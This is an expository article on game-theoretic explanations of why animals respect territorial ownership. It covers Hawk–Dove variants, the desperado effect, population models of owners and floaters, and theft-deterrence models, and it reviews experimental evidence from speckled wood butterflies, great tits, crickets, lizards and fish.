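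Suppose one possessor and two rivals contest a prize worth 2, and losing a fight reduces a player's payoff by 4. Under the owner's convention, the possessor fights and the rivals stay away, since a rival who attacked would average −1. Under the reverse convention, the possessor gives way, but both rivals are non-possessors, so the convention doesn't determine which of them should take the prize. If both fight, they average −1 each, and if neither does, they miss an easy gain. At equilibrium each rival fights 57% of the time, so they fight each other in about a third of contests.

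Both conventions are stable as long as nobody makes mistakes. Like Bilancini and colleagues, Wood chooses between them by adding occasional mistakes. In the example, the owner's convention breaks down if the share of non-possessors who fight rises from zero to 31%. The reverse convention breaks down if the same share falls from 57% to 31%, which takes fewer mistakes. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, even this difference makes respect for possession prevail in the long run.

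When fighting does little harm, the owner loses the advantage of being alone. Several non-owners can all profit from fighting at once, so they no longer need to settle which of them should fight. With three or more rivals, the reverse convention then lasts. With exactly two, Wood found that neither convention has the advantage and the population spends time at both.

Group sizes can matter even if only two people meet at a time. Wood considers the case where possessors and non-possessors are separate populations, as they might be if housing were the only property at issue. If non-possessors greatly outnumber possessors, mistakes by the smaller group are the easiest way to upset either convention. With V = 2 and C = 8, possessors who normally give way need to fight only a quarter of the time to upset the reverse convention, whereas possessors who normally fight would have to give way three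 quarters of the time to upset the owner's convention. The owner's convention is therefore much harder to dislodge.

This explanation gives owners no advantage in strength or motivation, so the objection about hidden advantages does not apply to it. It relies on random mistakes, a great deal of time, and either several rivals contesting the same thing or one group being much larger than the other. These assumptions suit a village better than a pair of animals that take turns as owner and intruder. They also limit what the model explains. When a possession is valuable compared with the cost of fighting for it, Wood predicts fierce competition rather than respect for the possessor.

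## Models in which territory value and the number of rivals respond to behaviour

The models described so far mostly treat the value of a territory, V, and the cost of losing a fight, C, as fixed numbers. In a real population, both depend on how the animals behave. A territory that rivals keep attacking is worth less than one its owner can hold for life. Deadly fights also reduce the number of rivals, which helps any animal waiting for an empty territory, and may leave more territories empty. Theorists call a model self-consistent if it derives V and C from the animals' behaviour. The first such models counted against Bourgeois, but later ones offered an explanation of why owners win that does not rely on owners being stronger or keener than intruders.

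### Intruders with nothing to lose

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) considered what an intruder loses if it fights and is defeated: the number of offspring it could have expected if it had retreated, minus the number it can expect after defeat. In a population that respects owners, an animal without a territory breeds only if it finds an empty one. If empty territories are rare, it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if defeat means certain death. It also has much to gain, because other animals will leave it alone if it wins.

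Suppose an owner can expect ten offspring, and an intruder that respects owners has a 1% chance of ever finding an empty territory. Retreating is then worth 0.1 offspring, so V is 9.9 and C is at most 0.1. Bourgeois requires C to be larger than V, but here C is about a hundred times smaller. Greater strength would hardly protect the owner either, since the intruder gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 1%.

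Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises only when territories last for some time, animals need one to breed, and few are empty. His exception was the speckled wood butterfly, whose males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The patches disappear within hours and new ones keep forming, so a male without one now may well have one later, and Bourgeois can be stable. He concluded that, in general, Bourgeois can settle only contests whose outcome is not very important to the animals.

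The argument also applies to cues other than ownership. Respecting any cue is unstable if some individuals would then lose for the rest of their lives, and Grafen called such cues divisive asymmetries. Adult size is one, because the smallest adult would always have to give way. Deference to older animals can be stable because the young will one day be old themselves, whereas a rule that favoured the young would give the old no reason to obey it. Leimar and McNamara give the extreme case of newly emerged honeybee queens, which have no future prospects to protect. At most one queen can inherit the colony, and the queens fight to the death.

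Grafen also doubted that observers could recognise respect for ownership. An intruder that knows it will give way has no reason to approach an owner. If it does approach, it may be checking whether the territory is empty or how strong the owner is. An observer would then record many quick retreats and very few serious fights, even if serious fights decide ownership.

### The same bargain for both sides

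The desperado effect threatens Bourgeois much more than the reverse rule. If intruders always take over, an animal without a territory can expect to have one soon, so it has a lot to lose by dying and C is large. An owner that leaves has prospects nearly as good as one that stays, so V is small. These are the conditions under which a convention can keep contests peaceful.

In a 1995 reply to Grafen, Ilan Eshel and Emilia Sansone argued, according to Kokko and colleagues, that fights make owners and intruders keep swapping roles, so the roles remain arbitrary and the reverse rule can prevail. Both sides weigh the same benefit of having the territory against the same danger of a fight. Desperation gives the intruder no advantage, because an owner that gives up its territory becomes a desperado too.

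Kokko and colleagues agreed that payoffs must depend on behaviour, but disputed that this leaves the roles arbitrary. Owners and intruders may face the same V and C at a given moment yet respond differently when the population becomes more aggressive. To show this, they modelled the births, deaths and movements of a whole population.

### A population of owners and floaters

The model has owners, who breed, and floaters, who have no territory. An owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every newborn starts out as a floater. The behaviour and the conditions of life come down to six quantities:

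- **x** is the probability that an owner is willing to fight, and **y** is the same probability for a floater.
- **μT** and **μF** are the death rates of owners and floaters from causes other than fighting.
- **ω** is the number of occupied territories that a floater inspects per unit of time.
- **δ** is the probability that the loser of a fight dies.

If only one of the two animals is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If both are willing, each wins half the time, and the loser leaves or dies. If neither is willing, one of them, picked at random, stays. When an owner dies from other causes, the nearest floater moves in.

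Fighting adds xyωδ/2 to each floater's death rate. It adds n times as much to each owner's, where n is the number of floaters per territory. In a population of constant size, births equal deaths, which gives

n = (1 − μT)/(μF + ωδxy).

The more the animals fight, the fewer floaters there are. A floater finds an empty territory at the rate μT/n, so its prospects improve when other floaters die. Fights don't create vacancies in this model, because the winner always survives and keeps the territory.

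These quantities determine the V and C of the ordinary Hawk–Dove game. V is an owner's expected reproduction minus a floater's. C is δ times a floater's expected reproduction, which a loser forfeits if it dies. As in the ordinary game, a floater gains by challenging if V > xC, and an owner gains by defending if V > yC, but here V and C change with x and y.

Kokko and colleagues plotted a case in which half of all defeats are fatal, floaters inspect ten territories per unit of time, and both background death rates are 0.5. Their equations give these values for four possible populations:

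| Population | Floaters per territory | Rate at which a floater finds a vacancy | V divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners defend, floaters never challenge | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Owners defend, floaters challenge 10% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone always fights | 0.09 | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| Owners leave, floaters always challenge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The ratio of V to C varies twentyfold across the four populations, though the species and its surroundings are the same. When floaters never challenge, V is twice C, so a floater that starts challenging (Grafen's desperado) does better than the rest. When everyone fights, V is less than C, and floaters do better to wait. In the outcome called partial respect, floaters challenge one time in ten. At that rate they do equally well by challenging or waiting, and owners do strictly better by defending.

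Selten's theorem does not exclude this mixture, because its proof applies only to fixed payoffs. Here, a floater that challenges more often is not directly penalised for meeting others like itself. But if floaters in general challenge more often, more of them die, and waiting becomes the better choice for the survivors.

### The four stable outcomes

Whatever the conditions, owners in a stable population either always defend or never do. If they always defend, the behaviour of floaters depends on

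y\* = μF[1 − (1 + δ)μT]/(δ²ωμT).

- **No respect:** if y\* is above 1, floaters always challenge and every meeting leads to a fight. This happens when floaters die young, owners live long, territories are hard to find and fights are fairly safe.
- **Partial respect:** if y\* is between 0 and 1, floaters challenge with that probability. They challenge less when fights are deadlier, when they come across more territories and when owners die sooner from other causes.
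- **Complete respect:** if y\* is below 0, floaters never challenge. This requires μT to be greater than 1/(1 + δ).

In the fourth outcome, the paradoxical one, owners never defend and floaters always take over. It is stable if δω(1 − μT)/μF + (1 + δ)μT is greater than 1. Kokko and colleagues proved that it is stable whenever partial or complete respect for owners is stable. A population in which nobody will fight is never stable, because a floater that challenges gets a territory without a fight.

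The condition for complete respect is very strict. An undisturbed owner's average number of offspring, 1/μT, must be below 1 + δ, so it must be below two even if every defeat is fatal. Equivalently, a floater that only waits must have a better than even chance of getting a territory in its lifetime. The model therefore confirms Grafen's objection for any species whose owners produce many more offspring than there are territories to fill. If μT in the worked case falls from 0.5 to 0.1, an undisturbed owner has ten offspring instead of two, y\* rises from 0.1 to 1.7, and everyone fights.

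Partial respect also resolves Grafen's puzzle about why intruders approach owners only to retreat, because floaters have a reason to visit occupied territories if some challenges succeed. In this model, partial respect comes from competition among floaters for empty territories, whereas in the repeated games that Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt studied, it comes from a mixture of Hawks and Bourgeois players who keep meeting the same opponent.

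### Why floaters back down and owners do not

When floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, so the survivors wait less time for a vacancy and have less to gain from further aggression. Aggression by owners also kills floaters, but it leaves each owner with fewer challengers, which makes its territory more valuable and more worth defending. Widespread defence by other owners therefore never removes an owner's reason to defend.

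The difference matters most when a population starts with everyone fighting. In the worked case, V is then only 0.57C, so both owners and floaters would do better to fight less. If both backed down equally fast, it would be hard to say which convention would result. But there are 11 territories for every floater, so a floater has ten fights per unit of time while an owner has only 0.9. In the equations that Kokko and colleagues used to trace evolution, selection on each role is proportional to how often it meets the other, so floaters' aggression falls about 11 times as fast as owners'. Floaters soon challenge so rarely that owners gain by defending again, and the population settles at partial respect for ownership.

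Kokko and colleagues checked how general this is by drawing 1,000 random sets of conditions, with the death rates and δ between 0 and 1 and ω between 0 and 10. Each population started with everyone fighting:

| Where the population ended up | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Everyone still fighting | 398 |
| Partial or complete respect for owners | 592 |
| Paradoxical outcome | 10 |

In the ten paradoxical cases, floaters had an average background death rate of only 0.0153, and owners' background death rate was on average 44 times that of floaters. This fits the explanation above, because floaters that live so long become numerous, and each owner then faces many challenges. But it is hard to think of animals for which holding a territory is so much more dangerous than wandering without one.

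Roughly half of the 592 cases were probably only partial respect, which can be weak, because the condition for complete respect holds in about 31% of random draws like these. The draws also don't represent real species. In half of them, an undisturbed owner has fewer than two offspring in its life, and these are the conditions that favour respect. The simulation gives good reason to expect respect for owners much more often than the reverse, but it is little evidence of how many species should show either.

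Differences in fighting ability strengthened respect for ownership without changing the pattern. In one case, where 35% of defeats were fatal, a population moved from universal fighting to partial respect when the stronger animal always won, but floaters still challenged owners 78% of the time. Owners in such a population may win most fights because strong animals have accumulated among them, so an observer could easily miss that intruders hardly respect ownership.

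### How much depends on the starting point

The paradoxical outcome remains stable in a wide range of conditions, so the argument depends on where evolution begins. In the worked case, a population in which owners never defend stays that way, because V is only a tenth of C and a lone defender would risk its life for very little. Kokko and colleagues start from universal fighting because they think the most likely ancestral state is one in which no convention exists yet and animals contest whatever they want. That is plausible for species in which territories had always been worth fighting over, but less obviously so for a species whose ancestors moved on when another animal arrived.

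Changing conditions might make the starting point matter less. For example, the population in the worked example might be following the reverse rule when territories become so hard to find that a floater inspects only 0.4 per unit of time instead of ten. Displaced owners could then no longer count on finding another territory soon, so the reverse rule would collapse and everyone would fight. If territories later became easy to find again, the population would evolve from universal fighting to partial respect. A change from partial respect to the reverse rule should be much rarer, because some outcome in which owners defend is stable under any conditions. Kokko and colleagues kept conditions constant, so this is an inference from their equations and still needs a simulation.

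Kokko and colleagues' model also leaves out the most natural disadvantage of the reverse rule, which is the breeding time lost when animals move. Animals in the model can keep displacing one another, as in Maynard Smith's infinite regress, but a new owner starts breeding at once and every territory is always in use, so constant turnover does not reduce the number of offspring the population produces. If moving took up breeding time, the reverse rule might be stable in fewer conditions than they found.

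### Later models

The 2019 paper *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* models the movement between roles more explicitly. It has a limited number of nest sites, which intruders inspect at random, and tracks how many carriers of each strategy are owners at any time. If there are 11 owners and seven intruders, two contests involve two of the 11 owners but two of the seven intruders, so an intruder is more likely than an owner to be in a contest. The older assumption that every animal is an owner half the time leaves out this difference. Either animal, including the winner, can die in a fight, so fights do leave nests empty. Kokko and colleagues had predicted that such deaths would strengthen their argument, because they give floaters another reason to wait.

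In this model, playing Hawk works better than playing Dove for both gaining and keeping a nest, but only animals that play Hawk risk dying in a fight. A strategy spreads if enough of its carriers own nests to make up for the deaths it causes among them. Bourgeois carriers keep their nests well but are slow to find new ones, while anti-Bourgeois carriers find nests quickly but lose them easily. How well each strategy does therefore depends on how many nests are free, which depends on how much the animals fight.

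Other models change what intruders respond to. Eshel and Sansone found in 2001 that deference to stronger animals can replace respect for owners when territories become scarcer and fights less damaging. In *Punish the thief*, intruders can tell how aggressive a particular owner is before trying to steal. Defence may therefore save the property, and it also discourages later attempts. This deterrence can make defence worthwhile even if the owner loses more by resisting a theft than by allowing it. Floaters in the model of Kokko and colleagues cannot judge individual owners in this way, so an owner gains no reputation by fighting.

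*Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) comes closer to Grafen's original concern. It uses a tug-of-war game between equally strong animals and a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation, which is stable unless one side has far more than the other. Equal strength is therefore not enough to protect possessions when some animals have very little to lose, which agrees with the desperado argument, although the game is different.

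## Whether an owner's threat to fight is credible

In Hawk–Dove, each contestant chooses between fighting and backing off without knowing what the other will do. Biologists compare this to making sealed bids. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* contrasts it with two-step models, where one animal claims a share of a resource and the other sees the claim before responding. Theft usually has two steps. By the time the owner decides whether to fight, the thief has already taken the resource, and the owner would risk injury on top of that loss by fighting. If thieves can foresee that owners won't fight, the threat that protects owners is not credible.

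### Respect or take, yield or fight

Berger and De Silva's *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) reduces the problem to two decisions. A challenger comes across an owner's food or tool, worth v, and either leaves it or takes it. If the challenger takes it, the owner either yields or fights. A fight gives each side an even chance of getting the object, but the expected damage exceeds the expected gain, so both lose c on average.

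| What happens | Challenger gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger respects | 0 | v |
| The challenger takes and the owner yields | v | 0 |
| The challenger takes and the owner fights | −c | −c |

Once the object has been taken, fighting lowers the owner's payoff by c, while yielding lowers it no further. "Take, and yield if robbed" is therefore an equilibrium. So is "respect, and fight if robbed", because a challenger who expects a fight does better to leave the object alone, and an owner who is never robbed never has to carry out the threat. Game theorists distrust this second equilibrium because it lacks subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be the best one at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. The threat would be credible if the owner were so attached to the object that losing it hurt more than a fight, but Berger and De Silva assume no such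 attachment.

Evolution undermines the threat in another way. As long as everyone respects property, owners who would fight and owners who would yield all keep v, so selection favors neither and the share of fighters drifts. Taking becomes profitable when that share falls below v/(c + v), which is one half if v and c are both 1. With these values, a taker loses 0.6 on average if 80% of owners would fight, but gains 0.2 if only 40% would. Takers then spread, and the remaining fighters disappear because they lose 1 at each taking while yielders lose nothing.

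"Respect, and fight if robbed" is therefore not an ESS. "Take, and yield if robbed" is one, because a player who departs from it in either role does strictly worse.

This result is less favourable to owners than that of the simultaneous game, where Bourgeois is an ESS whenever C exceeds V. The two games differ in what happens when neither side will fight. In Hawk–Dove, an owner who plays Dove against a Dove intruder gets only V/2, so owners gain by being ready to fight even if every intruder retreats. In the theft game, a challenger who respects ownership leaves the owner with the whole object, so the owner's readiness to fight earns nothing. The V/2 payoff suits two animals that are both still at a site and have to settle who stays, but it suits a case where the challenger is a passer-by who has already left much less well.

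### Paying to learn what an owner did last time

Even owners that would yield have a reason to announce that they will fight. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, argues that signals of an imminent threat lack credibility unless the signaller loses something by sending them. He adds that the receiver may benefit from remaining credibly ignorant of a threat. For example, dominant founding females of *Polistes* wasps rarely leave the nest and so may not respond to some threats from their subordinates.

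An owner's past behaviour is harder to fake. In earlier models of reputation, each owner either always fought or never did, and challengers learned which without losing any payoff. They knew in advance how an owner would respond, so the problem of credibility did not arise. In Berger and De Silva's model, learning about an owner reduces a challenger's payoff by a small amount, a, which might represent time spent listening to gossip. This makes respect for ownership harder to explain, because challengers won't accept that loss to learn about an individual owner if all owners behave alike.

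In the first version of the model, a challenger can give up some payoff to check an owner's reputation, which reflects only the owner's last response to a taking. The reputation is tough if the owner fought and weak if it yielded, and it stays the same while others respect the property. Challengers can always respect ownership, always take the property, or check and take only from weak owners.

Berger and De Silva plot the case v = c = 1 and a = 0.2. If a share f of owners always fights and the rest always yield, respecting earns 0, taking earns 1 − 2f and checking earns 0.8 − f. Taking is best when fewer than 20% of owners fight, checking when between 20% and 80% do, and respecting when more than 80% do. An owner who fights loses 1 against an unconditional taker and saves 1 against a checker, so fighting is better than yielding as long as checkers outnumber takers.

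With these payoffs, we can trace what happens if people occasionally switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. Suppose that at first every challenger takes and half the owners fight. Fighting does worse than yielding, so fighters decline, while checking does better than taking, so checkers multiply. If both sides adapt at the same speed, checkers come to outnumber takers when a quarter of owners still fight. Fighting then does better than yielding, the share of fighters climbs past 80%, and challengers stop checking and simply respect ownership.

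If only 30% of owners had fought at the start, their share would have dropped below 20% while takers still outnumbered checkers. Checking would then have stopped being worthwhile, and the population would have ended with intruders taking and owners yielding. With the rest of the starting point unchanged, the dividing line is 40% of owners fighting. It falls to 10% if checking reduces an intruder's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.2, which leaves only a small range of starting points from which respect for ownership fails to develop.

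Berger and De Silva describe checkers as a catalyst because they bring about respect for owners and then die out. If the share of fighters later drifts below 80%, checking becomes advantageous again and favors owners who fight. This happens well before the share falls to 50%, the point at which individuals would be better off taking indiscriminately. No single mix of fighters and yielders is an ESS, but the whole set of mixes in which most owners would fight is stable, so a population can drift within the set without losing respect for owners.

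An owner can fight only some of the time and still often look tough. If 60% of challengers respect, 30% check and 10% take, an owner who fights half the time looks tough in 80% of encounters, because checkers leave her alone until she yields to a taker. Her average payoff is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for an owner who always fights and 0.60 for one who never does. In general, her gain over an owner who never fights is the share of time she looks tough multiplied by a factor that does not depend on how often she fights. She therefore does best by always fighting or never fighting, and owners who randomise disappear.

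Berger and De Silva also simulated 10,000 agents who made mistakes and, instead of calculating a best reply, copied whichever strategy had earned their acquaintances the highest payoffs. In one run, with v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1, about 70% of challengers came to respect ownership unconditionally and about 20% checked, while small shares still took or fought. Challengers did not come to respect ownership when fighting did little harm.

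### When challengers know too much

In the second version, challengers who give up some payoff to check an owner's record see enough of her past responses to learn her probability of fighting, Q. They do best to take if Q is below v/(c + v) and to respect her ownership if it is above. With v = c = 1, an owner who fights slightly more than half the time gets the same respect from checkers as one who always fights, and she loses less to challengers who always take.

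Owners therefore cluster around one half, and the differences between them become too small to justify checking. Challengers who always respect ownership replace those who check. With few checkers left, owners gain nothing from being ready to fight, so owners who yield return, challengers who take follow them, and the population ends at take-and-yield.

The simulations showed the same sequence when v was 1, c was 1.5 and challengers saw 35 past responses. The indifference point was 0.4, and owners' fighting probabilities gathered near it before respect collapsed. As Berger and De Silva lengthened the record that challengers could see, owners' payoffs declined gradually and then dropped suddenly at a critical length. The result could matter for software agents that can read each other's strategies, as they do in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026).

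Berger and De Silva call this a social dilemma, in which each challenger prefers more information but society ends in anarchy if everyone has it. The payoffs don't quite support that description. Each person is as likely to be the challenger as the owner, so if challengers always take and owners always yield, everyone gets v/2 on average, the same as when everyone respects ownership. Fights during the transition reduce payoffs, but any lasting harm would have to come from something outside the game, such as people no longer making tools because others will take them.

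### Fighting thieves without stopping them

Hinsch and Komdeur's *Punish the thief* (2017) reaches a more favourable conclusion about well-informed intruders. It covers resources that can be shared, such as the food in a territory, but not takeovers of the whole territory. An intruder either steals or looks for food elsewhere. A thief gets an amount of food T if the owner concedes and a smaller amount S if the owner attacks, and both animals also lose something by fighting. When intruders cannot tell owners apart, selection favours defence only if the food it saves, T − S, is worth more than what the owner loses by fighting, so an owner that cannot save any food should never fight.

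That changes when intruders respond to how aggressive a particular owner is. Suppose a thief takes 1 unit of food whether or not the owner attacks, and the owner loses the equivalent of another 0.5 units by attacking. If intruders steal from a peaceful owner 80% of the time and from one who always attacks 30% of the time, the peaceful owner loses 0.8 units on average and the aggressive one loses 0.45. Attacking benefits the owner by deterring thefts, although it doesn't recover any food. Hinsch and Komdeur therefore treat defence and punishment as two ends of a continuum.

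Age, physical condition or random mutation makes some owners more likely to attack than others. Intruders become cautious because they gain by avoiding the dangerous owners. This caution in turn rewards aggression in owners, so each trait strengthens selection for the other.

Hinsch and Komdeur tested this in a simulation of 500 owners and 500 floaters, which initially neither defended nor showed caution. Floaters remembered how often each owner in their neighbourhood had attacked them. After 20,000 generations, owners defended and theft was rare, even when fights substantially reduced fitness and driving a thief away saved no food. When floaters could not respond to individual owners, ownership evolved only if fights reduced fitness very little, although defence in those runs was fully effective.

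The feedback could still fail if fighting had an especially high cost for owners and caution also had a high cost. Making 10% of the population tough, so that their cost of fighting as owners was only a fifth of the usual level, was enough to restore it. Letting floaters compare two territories before deciding whether to intrude was also enough.

Intruders' knowledge of how often owners fight therefore sustains ownership in Hinsch and Komdeur's model, whereas it destroys respect in the second version of Berger and De Silva's. The most likely reason is that intruders respond to this knowledge differently in the two models. Berger and De Silva's checkers respect every owner above a threshold, so an owner gains nothing from being any readier to fight. Hinsch and Komdeur's floaters steal steadily less as the chance of an attack rises, so every increase in aggression deters some theft.

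The amount of variation also matters, because caution has no value if all owners are alike. Hinsch and Komdeur acknowledge that their mutation rates are relatively high, but point out that real owners also differ for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as experience and territory quality. If they are right, researchers who measure only the food an owner saves in a fight will underestimate the value of defence.

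### When one side has much more

Neither theft model accounts for how much the two sides already own. Berger and De Silva give every object the same value and assign its owner at random in each encounter. In Hare, Reeve and Blossey's *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016), however, Restraint With Retaliation stops being stable once one side owns far more than the other.

A simpler contest than their tug-of-war shows how inequality can have this effect. Suppose two equally strong animals fight, the winner takes everything both of them hold, and each loses 0.5 by fighting. If each holds 1, an attacker can expect to end up with only 0.5, so it does better not to attack. If one holds 1 and the other holds 3, each can expect to end up with 1.5, so the poorer animal gains by attacking and the richer one loses. An animal holding 1 gains by attacking once its rival holds more than 2. Beyond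 that point, the threat of retaliation still deters the richer animal from attacking but no longer deters the poorer one.

The basic Hawk–Dove game does not account for the contestants' other possessions. Grafen's desperadoes had no territory, but the limit that Hare and colleagues found also applies when both animals own something.

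## Evidence from animals

The speckled wood butterfly, Grafen's exception to the desperado argument, was also the first animal that seemed to follow the Bourgeois rule. The British zoologist Nick Davies studied it in 1976 and published his results in 1978 under the subtitle "the resident always wins". Later work on the same species mostly contradicted him. In many other animals, owners do usually win. Kokko and colleagues found reports of this pattern, known as the prior-residence effect, in species from sea urchins to mammals. Researchers disagree about whether owners win because they are owners or because they tend to be stronger, warmer or keener to fight.

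### Davies's sunspot experiment

Davies had planned to study pied wagtails, small birds that defend stretches of river. He wanted to know whether a newcomer becomes harder to evict the longer it has held a territory, but he couldn't catch the birds. He explained in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he was living in Wytham Woods near Oxford at the time and that the butterflies there were much easier to catch.

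Male speckled woods perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females, while other males patrol the canopy. When a canopy male comes down to an occupied sunspot, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the newcomer leaves. Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pen and tried four things:

1. He netted owners and kept them. Each time, a newcomer settled in the empty sunspot and began to defend it, so other males did want these places.
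2. He released the original owner once a newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for a few minutes and the original owner for several hours.
3. He released netted owners onto empty sunspots to check that the net had not harmed them. They all quickly took up their places again.
4. He slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. As he remembers it, he managed this only five times. When the two males met, they fought far harder than usual.

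The second result surprised Davies, who had expected the old owner to chase the newcomer off. Strength alone does not easily explain this result, because the same male won as an owner and lost as an intruder on the same day. The third experiment was a weaker check than it looks, because it showed that a netted male could still occupy a sunspot but not that he could still fight for one.

The fights between two owners fit the Bourgeois rule, since neither male had reason to behave as an intruder, but they would also fit other explanations. If sitting in a sunspot makes a male warmer or more determined, two males that have both been sitting in one should fight hard.

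Little was at stake in these contests. Davies spent seven and a half hours in an ash tree comparing the canopy with the ground. He saw more females visit the sunspots, though he considers the statistical evidence weak. Vacancies came up so often that most canopy males eventually got a turn, "almost like seats on a bus". He still believes that intruders left quickly because a place that would soon be free was not worth a long fight. That explains why the contests were short, but not why the newcomer always won.

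Davies also suggested why these butterflies might use ownership as a cue when wagtails do not. A wagtail that gets to know its stretch of river has more to lose than a stranger. A sunspot drifts 20 or 30 metres across the woodland floor in a day, so its owner never builds up this kind of knowledge.

### The same butterfly in Sweden

Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed contests in Sweden and concluded that prior ownership did not determine who won. They saw 17 cases in which an owner left for a few minutes, returned to find a newcomer in his sunspot, and took the spot back. These owners had left on their own, whereas Davies had caught the owners in his study with a net.

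The Swedish contests were also longer at first, averaging 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days of the study but 10 seconds after a week. Wickman and Wiklund suggested that sunlit patches matter less as meeting places when the whole wood is warm, so males have less to fight for as the season advances. Davies worked in July and August of an exceptionally hot summer, which may be why the males he watched gave up so fast.

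Warmth might also explain why the newcomers won in Davies's experiment. In 1998, Stutt and Willmer asked in the title of a paper on speckled wood butterflies whether the hottest males always win. A newcomer warms up in the sunspot while the netted owner may cool down, so the newcomer could have had an advantage in flight when the owner returned. Davies had not considered this because males in the canopy are in warm sunshine too. He told Sridhar that later studies have cast doubt on the temperature explanation, though he suspects that owners and intruders usually differ in fighting ability.

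Kemp and Wiklund's *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) reported that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their experiments supported a version of Parker's sorting process, in which naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents. This accounts well for the returning owners of 1983, but poorly for Davies's newcomers, which had settled in empty sunspots without beating another male.

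Temperament also mattered in a later study, *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*. The more active and exploratory males tended to win, while age and body shape made little difference. None of the males had been in a contest before, so earlier victories could not have made them more active.

### What half an hour in a sunspot is worth

Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund (2010) tested whether experience of a sunspot changes how hard a male fights for it. The blog post *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) describes the design. The researchers put two males in a large outdoor cage with one good sunspot and waited until one had won it. They then removed the winner and left the loser in possession for 30 minutes. During that time, 30 of these losers repeatedly met a female and another 30 stayed alone. The researchers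 then returned the original winner to the cage.

Half of the males that had met females now beat the male that had beaten them earlier, and their fights were longer and more intense. Most of the males that had been alone quickly lost again. These losses count more against the Bourgeois explanation, because the males had held the sunspot for half an hour, when a minute or two had been enough in Wytham Woods.

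The males that had met females were no stronger than before, but they had reason to expect more females. Leimar and McNamara see the result as broadly what theory predicts for a war of attrition in which the prize is worth more to some contestants than to others. Ownership would then be an asymmetry correlated with the value of the prize.

The caption to Oxford University Press' textbook film *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting* now describes the claim that the resident always wins as rejected. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, goes further and suggests that the butterflies may not be fighting at all. The paper points out that butterflies have no weapons, and that nobody has shown that a male can hurt a rival or tell in flight whether another butterfly is male. Two males may therefore chase each other because each takes the other for a possible mate. The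 contest would then end when one decides that the other is probably not a receptive female.

The same idea may explain how marking butterflies can affect their contests. Males with a red dot won more contests than males with a green one, and *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* suggests that red made them less attractive, so other males stopped chasing them sooner. Davies used several colours and regrets not checking whether they affected the outcome. Colour is unlikely to explain his results, because the same males went from winning to losing with the same marks.

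If Takeuchi is right, C is negligible for these butterflies, and neither Davies's experiment nor the Swedish ones can test the Hawk–Dove model. The idea fits some species less well. Males of *Actinote pellenea*, for example, grab each other and fall to the ground in 10% of contests, and the larger male tends to win. Takeuchi accepts that ordinary contest models may apply to such cases.

### Separating strength from value

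Removing an owner and letting it return later is still a useful experiment, because the explanations predict different results:

| Why owners win | The old owner returns after a short absence | The old owner returns after a long absence |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership is a convention | The newcomer wins, or both fight as owners | The same |
| Stronger animals become owners | The old owner usually wins | The old owner usually wins |
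| A territory becomes more valuable to its holder over time | The old owner usually wins | The newcomer wins more often |
| Possession itself gives an advantage in a fight | The newcomer wins once it has the advantage | The newcomer wins |

The British zoologist John Krebs described an experiment on great tits in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* (1982). He removed resident pairs and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to win. The contests also became fiercer with time, then milder again. This is what one would expect if the territory gradually becomes more valuable to the newcomers, since the two sides are most evenly matched at an intermediate stage. Joseph Tobias argued in 1997, from work on robins, that a territory's value can grow with the time an owner has spent there.

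Great tits therefore behave as Davies had expected his wagtails to. According to a University of Maryland lecture slide, *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, similar bird studies often find that the previous owner regains its territory.

Male field crickets defend burrows, which protect them from predators and attract females. *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, a review of the mechanisms behind cricket fights, describes submissive males that became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect became significant after two minutes in the shelter, peaked after 15, and declined within about 15 minutes of the shelter's removal. A tendency for better fighters to become owners cannot explain this, because the males were submissive to begin with.

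Researchers usually take such a change as a sign that the animal values the shelter more, but it might equally be how the animal follows a Bourgeois rule. A cricket that follows the rule needs something that makes it fight as an owner and retreat as an intruder, and a burst of aggression on taking possession would do that. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to know whether the burrow, which would shelter either cricket, is worth more to the resident than to the intruder.

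Ownership can outweigh size in contests between lizards. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, a study of an Australian dragon lizard, found that small residents were more likely than not to beat larger intruders, but that the larger lizard won more often when neither was a resident. The researchers controlled for body temperature and diet, and their design ruled out the possibility that residents were better fighters. They nevertheless rejected the Bourgeois explanation because contests often escalated to wrestling. Frequent escalation is a good argument against complete respect for ownership, but a weak one against partial respect, under which any challenge by an intruder leads to a fight.

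Pearl cichlids, a South American fish, respond to both ownership and signs of strength. *Intruder traits modulate aggressive behavior of territory owners* reports that residents usually won, while neither fish had an advantage in a neutral tank. Residents attacked dark intruders, whose colour signals low rank, more than those intruders attacked them. When the intruder had the pale colour of a dominant fish, the two attacked each other about equally.

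Some possessions make their holder a better fighter. Kokko and colleagues cite studies of gobies and fiddler crabs in which an animal defending a burrow is in a better position to fight than one outside it. Burrow owners would then win even if every intruder ignored ownership.

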